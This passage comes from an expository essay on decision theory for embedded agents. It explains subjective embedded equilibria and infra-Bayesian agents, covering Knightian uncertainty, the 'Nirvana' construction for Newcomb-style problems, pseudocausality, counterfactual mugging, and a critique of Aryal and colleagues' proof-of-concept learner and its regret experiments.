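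To define these values in the limit, Meulemans and colleagues take a sequence of beliefs that give the untaken act a smaller and smaller probability, and see where the conditional probabilities end up. Different sequences lead to different answers. Suppose that the twins now cooperate with certainty, for a reward of 2 each, and let ε be a probability that shrinks towards zero:

| What has probability ε | Twin's act if the agent defects | Value of defecting |
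|---|---|---|
| Both defect | defects | 1 |
| Only the agent defects | cooperates | 3 |
| Both act at random | cooperates half the time | 2 |

In the limit, all three sets of beliefs make mutual cooperation certain, and the agent never observes anything else. Yet cooperating is better than defecting in the first row, worse in the second and equally good in the third. The agent's decision depends on why it thinks it might have defected, and it cannot learn which explanation is right from anything it observes while cooperating.

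Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents are also unsure how rewards work, any deterministic policies in any environment form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. For example, an agent might believe that any departure from its routine would be catastrophic, and so never depart from it and learn otherwise. Conventional Bayesian agents have the same problem, so modelling oneself as part of the universe neither creates nor solves it.

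The usual remedy is to explore, and Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting existing exploration methods to embedded agents. But exploring at random could also undermine the cooperation that joint beliefs make possible. If each twin occasionally decided whether to defect by tossing its own coin, the agent would sometimes defect while its twin cooperated, and would get a payoff of 3. It would then learn that defecting gives a higher payoff, unless it treated those rounds separately from the ones in which it chose by reasoning. The learners in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem similarly learn to take both boxes.

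## Infra-Bayesian agents: a set of hypotheses in place of one probability

An agent that models itself as part of the world still needs the true world among its hypotheses, which is difficult when that world includes the agent and others that predict it. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing in 2020, lets a hypothesis leave part of the world undescribed. The agent gives up the single probability distribution but keeps the ordinary causal order, so in Newcomb's problem, every environment it considers has the contents of the box settled before it acts.

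### Uncertainty without probabilities

*Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022) uses a world of two bits to show how a Bayesian agent can go wrong when it gives the true world no probability. Suppose the agent gives some probability to 00, 01 and 10 but none to 11, and the world is 11. When the agent sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain that the second is 0.

With two bits, the agent could add the missing possibility, but it can't do this for a world more complicated than itself. Kosoy and Appel, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), therefore look for agents that do well whenever the world has some simple property they can use, however complicated the rest of it is.

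Such an agent needs a way to have no opinion about the rest. *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities, not even 50%, which would be a definite claim about how often something happens. Infra-Bayesianism represents it by a set of probability distributions. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits. The hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is zero is the set of *all* distributions that make this certain, including those in which the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern that no program could compute. For a single event, the set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

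Without a single probability, an act has no single expected utility. The agent finds each policy's lowest expected utility across the set of hypotheses and chooses the policy for which this value is highest. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal et al.) gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays $1 with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change on every play, and an opponent may even set them. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent plays the second machine.

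An infra-Bayesian agent can also have several hypotheses and give them ordinary prior weights. If w(H) is the weight of hypothesis H, the value of a policy π is:

V(π) = Σ w(H) × (lowest expected utility of π in any environment in H), summed over every H

The agent is therefore pessimistic only *within* each hypothesis. Between hypotheses, it averages as any Bayesian would.

### One hypothesis, two environments

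Suppose Newcomb's predictor is perfect. Kosoy argues that an agent generally cannot predict something that is predicting it, so the agent treats its uncertainty about the prediction as Knightian. Its hypothesis contains two environments. In one, the predictor expected the agent to take one box and filled the opaque box. In the other, the predictor expected the agent to take both and left the opaque box empty.

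Worst-case reasoning alone leads an agent to take both boxes. The worst case for either choice is that the opaque box is empty, and the agent then gets $1,000 if it takes both boxes and $0 if it takes only the opaque one.

Kosoy and Appel get a different answer by writing a policy into each environment, namely the one that the predictor expects. If the agent ever acts against that policy, it receives an unlimited reward, which they call "Nirvana":

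| | Full, one-boxing predicted | Empty, two-boxing predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | unlimited | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | unlimited | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. It never expects to collect the unlimited reward, because a case with unlimited reward can't be the worst case. The reward's only effect is to exclude the two combinations in which the predictor is wrong from the worst-case calculation.

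The two environments have to belong to the same hypothesis. If they were separate hypotheses with a prior weight of one half each, both acts would have a 50% chance of unlimited reward, and the agent could not rank them.

Within each environment, the box's contents do not depend on the act, as a two-boxer would insist. But the worst environment for taking one box is the first, and the worst for taking both is the second, so the agent judges the two acts against different states. Savage's formula rules this out because it uses the same weights for every act. Kosoy and Appel imagine an adversary, "Murphy", who sees the agent's policy and then picks the environment. The policy can therefore affect which environment Murphy picks, although no act affects the past.

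The result can also look like ordinary causation. In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, Brittany Gelb points out that her version of this hypothesis is equivalent to a single environment in which the agent finds the one box full if it takes only that box and empty if it takes both. The agent would have the same expectations under Price's graph, which has an arrow from act to prediction.

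The construction works only for policies that don't randomize. An agent that tossed its own coin to decide would have a 50% chance of acting against whichever policy was written into the environment, so its expected reward would be unlimited in every environment. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat a coin as part of the environment. The agent can choose to toss it and act on the result, but a predictor may be able to foresee how it lands.

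### When the predictor makes mistakes

With a perfect predictor, it makes no difference whether the agent gets the unlimited reward for proving the forecast wrong or for violating the policy written into the environment. The choice matters with a 99% accurate predictor, because if a wrong forecast earned the reward, either act would have a 1% chance of earning it, and both would have unlimited expected value.

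Kosoy and Appel avoid this by attaching the reward to violations of the written policy. The box now has a 99% chance of being full in the environment for one-boxing and a 1% chance in the environment for two-boxing. Each environment is the worst case for its own choice, so the expected payoffs are the familiar $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

The infra-Bayesian agent can do better when the predictor is slightly unreliable than when it is perfectly reliable. An example is the transparent-box problem, where the presence of the million depends on what the agent would do on seeing it. The best policy there, which we call the selective policy, is to take one box if the million is present and both if it is not.

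With a perfect predictor, the selective policy should earn $1,000,000. But the agent's hypothesis also includes an environment whose written policy is "always take both". There the second box is empty, and the selective agent takes both boxes, as the written policy requires. It would act differently if it saw a full box, but it never sees one, so it never contradicts the prediction or earns the unlimited reward. The selective policy therefore has a worst case of $1,000, the same as always taking both, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better policy.

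If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the box in that environment is sometimes full. The selective agent then takes one box, violates the written policy and gets the unlimited reward. Even a 1% chance of this means that environment is no longer the worst case. The selective policy is therefore worth $990,010, as it was for an updateless agent, while always taking both boxes is worth only $11,000.

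This example also shows why the reward has to be so large. Kosoy and Appel consider a finite reward as a neater alternative but acknowledge that it handles fewer problems. With opaque boxes and a perfect predictor, a reward of $1,000,000 would produce the same worst cases as an unlimited one. With transparent boxes and a 1% error rate, the reward would have to be about $99 million because the agent has only a 1% chance of getting it, and it would have to be larger still if the predictor made fewer mistakes.

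### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal beliefs

Kosoy and Appel classify beliefs by how much influence the agent's policy may have on the world:

| Belief | What the policy can influence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | what the agent observes after it acts | opaque box |
| Pseudocausal | also what it observes before it acts, through situations that have some chance of arising | transparent boxes, 99% accurate predictor |
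| Acausal | anything, including through situations that never arise | transparent boxes, perfect predictor |

The scale is cumulative, so every causal belief also counts as pseudocausal, and every pseudocausal belief as acausal.

A *causal* belief is a set of ordinary environments, which respond only to what the agent has already done. The opaque-box problem fits this description because the agent sees the money only after choosing, and Gelb's single environment produces the right observations. "Causal" here refers only to the form of the belief, which leaves open whether the act causes the money to be there.

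No ordinary environment can represent the transparent boxes, because what the agent sees before acting depends on what it would do next. A *pseudocausal* belief allows this dependence within limits. If a course of events is possible under one policy, it must also be possible under any other policy that would act identically throughout it. So what happens can't depend on what a policy would do in a situation that has no chance of arising.

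The perfect transparent-box predictor breaks this rule. The outcome "the box is empty and the agent takes both" is possible for an agent that always takes both. The selective agent would also take both if it saw an empty box, but the predictor never leaves its box empty. Only an *acausal* belief can describe such a predictor. If the predictor has a 1% error rate, both agents sometimes see a full box and act differently, so the predictor satisfies the rule.

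Gelb reports a theorem that this method recovers the best policy whenever pseudocausality holds. Kosoy told Filan that pseudocausality might be a reasonable standard of fairness, since an environment that violates it can punish an agent for what the agent would do in circumstances with zero probability. She was not sure, and described two ways around the restriction, both of which she called "a little hacky". One gives those circumstances an infinitely small probability, which complicates the mathematics. The other makes the agent occasionally deviate from what it intended, so that it reveals its policy in every circumstance.

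Functional decision theory has no such restriction and recommends the selective policy even when the predictor is perfect. But applying it requires determining what would follow if the agent's decision procedure returned a different output from the one it actually returns, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent only has to know which acts would contradict which predictions.

### Remembering what did not happen

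Worst-case reasoning creates a difficulty of its own when the agent learns something. Kosoy and Appel illustrate it with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward in one of two environments:

- In the first, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

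Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is clearly sensible, since it helps in the first environment and makes no difference in the second. The agent must then decide what to say if the coin lands heads. In each sum below, the first number comes from the possibility of tails and the second from the possibility of heads:

| If the coin lands heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
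|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent should plan to say "tails". If the coin lands heads and the agent updates each environment by Bayes' rule, it ignores what would have happened if the coin had landed tails. Either answer then earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

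To prevent this, Kosoy and Appel make the agent carry forward what it would have earned on the branch that didn't happen. Each possibility in the set becomes a probability distribution μ with two extra numbers, a scale λ and an offset b. Its value is:

λ × (expected reward under μ) + b

After heads, λ is 0.5 in both environments, while b is 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. These numbers reproduce the table, so the agent still says "tails". A final rescaling does not change the ranking. Unlike Bayes' rule, this update depends on the agent's utilities and on what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

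The offset makes the agent updateless in MacDermott and colleagues' sense. Gelb applies the theory to *counterfactual mugging*, where a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay. The infra-Bayesian agent still takes the $10,000 tails branch into account, so it pays. Paying on heads is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. The same agent refuses to pay the blackmailer who writes about termites.

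### A working program

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner. A set of distributions usually has infinitely many members, but the program stores only the set's corners, because the worst case over the whole set always occurs at one of them. It represents each corner as a distribution with a scale and an offset. An update moves the corners without adding new ones.

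The program averages hypotheses when the agent has probabilities for them. When the agent has Knightian uncertainty about them instead, the program puts their corners in one list and takes the lowest value. If the list has only one entry, the agent should behave like an ordinary Bayesian, and on four slot-machine problems its choices and results matched a Bayesian learner's exactly.

In the Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability p, and a predictor with accuracy α fills the opaque box with probability:

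q = p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The average reward is 10q + (1 − p), because the agent gets the extra dollar whenever it takes both. This increases with p if 10 × (2α − 1) is greater than 1, which means that α must be above 0.55:

| Predictor's accuracy | Always take one box | Always take both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.75 | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| 1.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

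The program chose the better policy at every accuracy tested, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the best possible.

This supports the theory less than it appears to. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn. It also does not need the unlimited reward, because the program calculates the contents of the box directly from the agent's policy. Any program that maximized the formula above would do equally well.

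Aryal and colleagues also conclude that their agent outperforms classical decision theories, but they did not run causal or evidential agents on the problem. They argue that a causal decision theorist would take both boxes. They accept that an evidential one would take one box and earn the same reward as their agent, but object that its reason would be wrong. The comparison agents in their other experiments are Bayesian learners playing slot machines, where nothing predicts the player's choices.

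### Is the answer written in by hand?

The unlimited reward can seem chosen to produce the desired answer. One reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that the agent behaves like an evidential decision theorist who assigns zero probability to a wrong prediction, and that the unlimited reward only disguises this. The reply accepted this for Newcomb's problem but not for counterfactual mugging, where the two agents act differently.

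The agent takes one box because the combinations in which the predictor is wrong have been removed, not because it is pessimistic. An optimistic agent, which judges each act by its *best* case, would make the same choice if a contradiction brought an unlimited loss instead of an unlimited reward. Taking one box would again be worth $1,000,000 and taking both $1,000.

Kosoy answers that the reward is a crude way to represent impossibility. If an act contradicts the prediction, the hypothesis can assign it an empty set of outcomes, and by mathematical convention the minimum of an empty set is infinite. Gelb avoids infinity by measuring results as losses between 0 and 1 and letting the probabilities in an environment add up to less than 1. The missing probability represents a contradiction and adds no loss, so it doesn't help an adversary trying to maximize the agent's loss.

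This makes the reward less arbitrary, but someone still has to declare which acts contradict which predictions. A two-boxer can accept that the predictor will never be wrong and still think that she could take both boxes when both are full, even though she won't.

A better defence is that the agent could learn this hypothesis. Kosoy considers an agent that plays the same game many times. It never sees a prediction fail, so the hypothesis that contradictions bring unlimited reward always fits its experience. She says that if the agent's prior includes this hypothesis and the problem is pseudocausal, the agent's payoff will approach that of the best policy. The value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied have no such guarantee.

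This gives the agent a practical reason to use the hypothesis, but the prior must already contain it. Experience also cannot show whether a contradiction is impossible or just never happens. The 2026 program does not test this defence, because its agent already knows how the predictor works.

### The price of pessimism

A reader of the same introduction wondered whether an agent that considers every possible environment would act as if it lived in the worst possible world and do "crazy things". The prior over hypotheses is meant to prevent this. A hypothesis that caps the probability of a disaster can gain weight from experience, and the agent then plans accordingly. But the agent remains pessimistic about anything its hypotheses leave open.

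In the example with two slot machines, the agent always plays the second, even if the first has paid out more often for thousands of rounds, because an opponent could be luring it into switching. If there is no opponent and the machines pay out with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, the agent earns an average of $0.30 a round less than it would on the first machine, forever. But someone who always plays the first machine could average up to $0.50 a round less than on the second, if the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. A Bayesian who treats all the allowed probabilities as equally likely would also start with the second machine.

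Aryal and colleagues measured the cost more directly with a trap. One machine pays $1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a "risky" world, the better machine also has a small chance of costing the player $1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents assign it either 99% or 1%. *Regret* is how much less an agent earns, on average, than someone who knew the true world:

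| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Pessimism protects the agent from a badly wrong prior but gives it no advantage over a Bayesian whose prior is right. When nearly all worlds are safe, the pessimistic agent's median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's. The gap between the machines is $0.40 a play, so a regret of 39.6 equals choosing the worse machine 99 times. The experiment leaves out a Bayesian with a moderate prior, such as 50%, who might have avoided the trap without a new theory of uncertainty.
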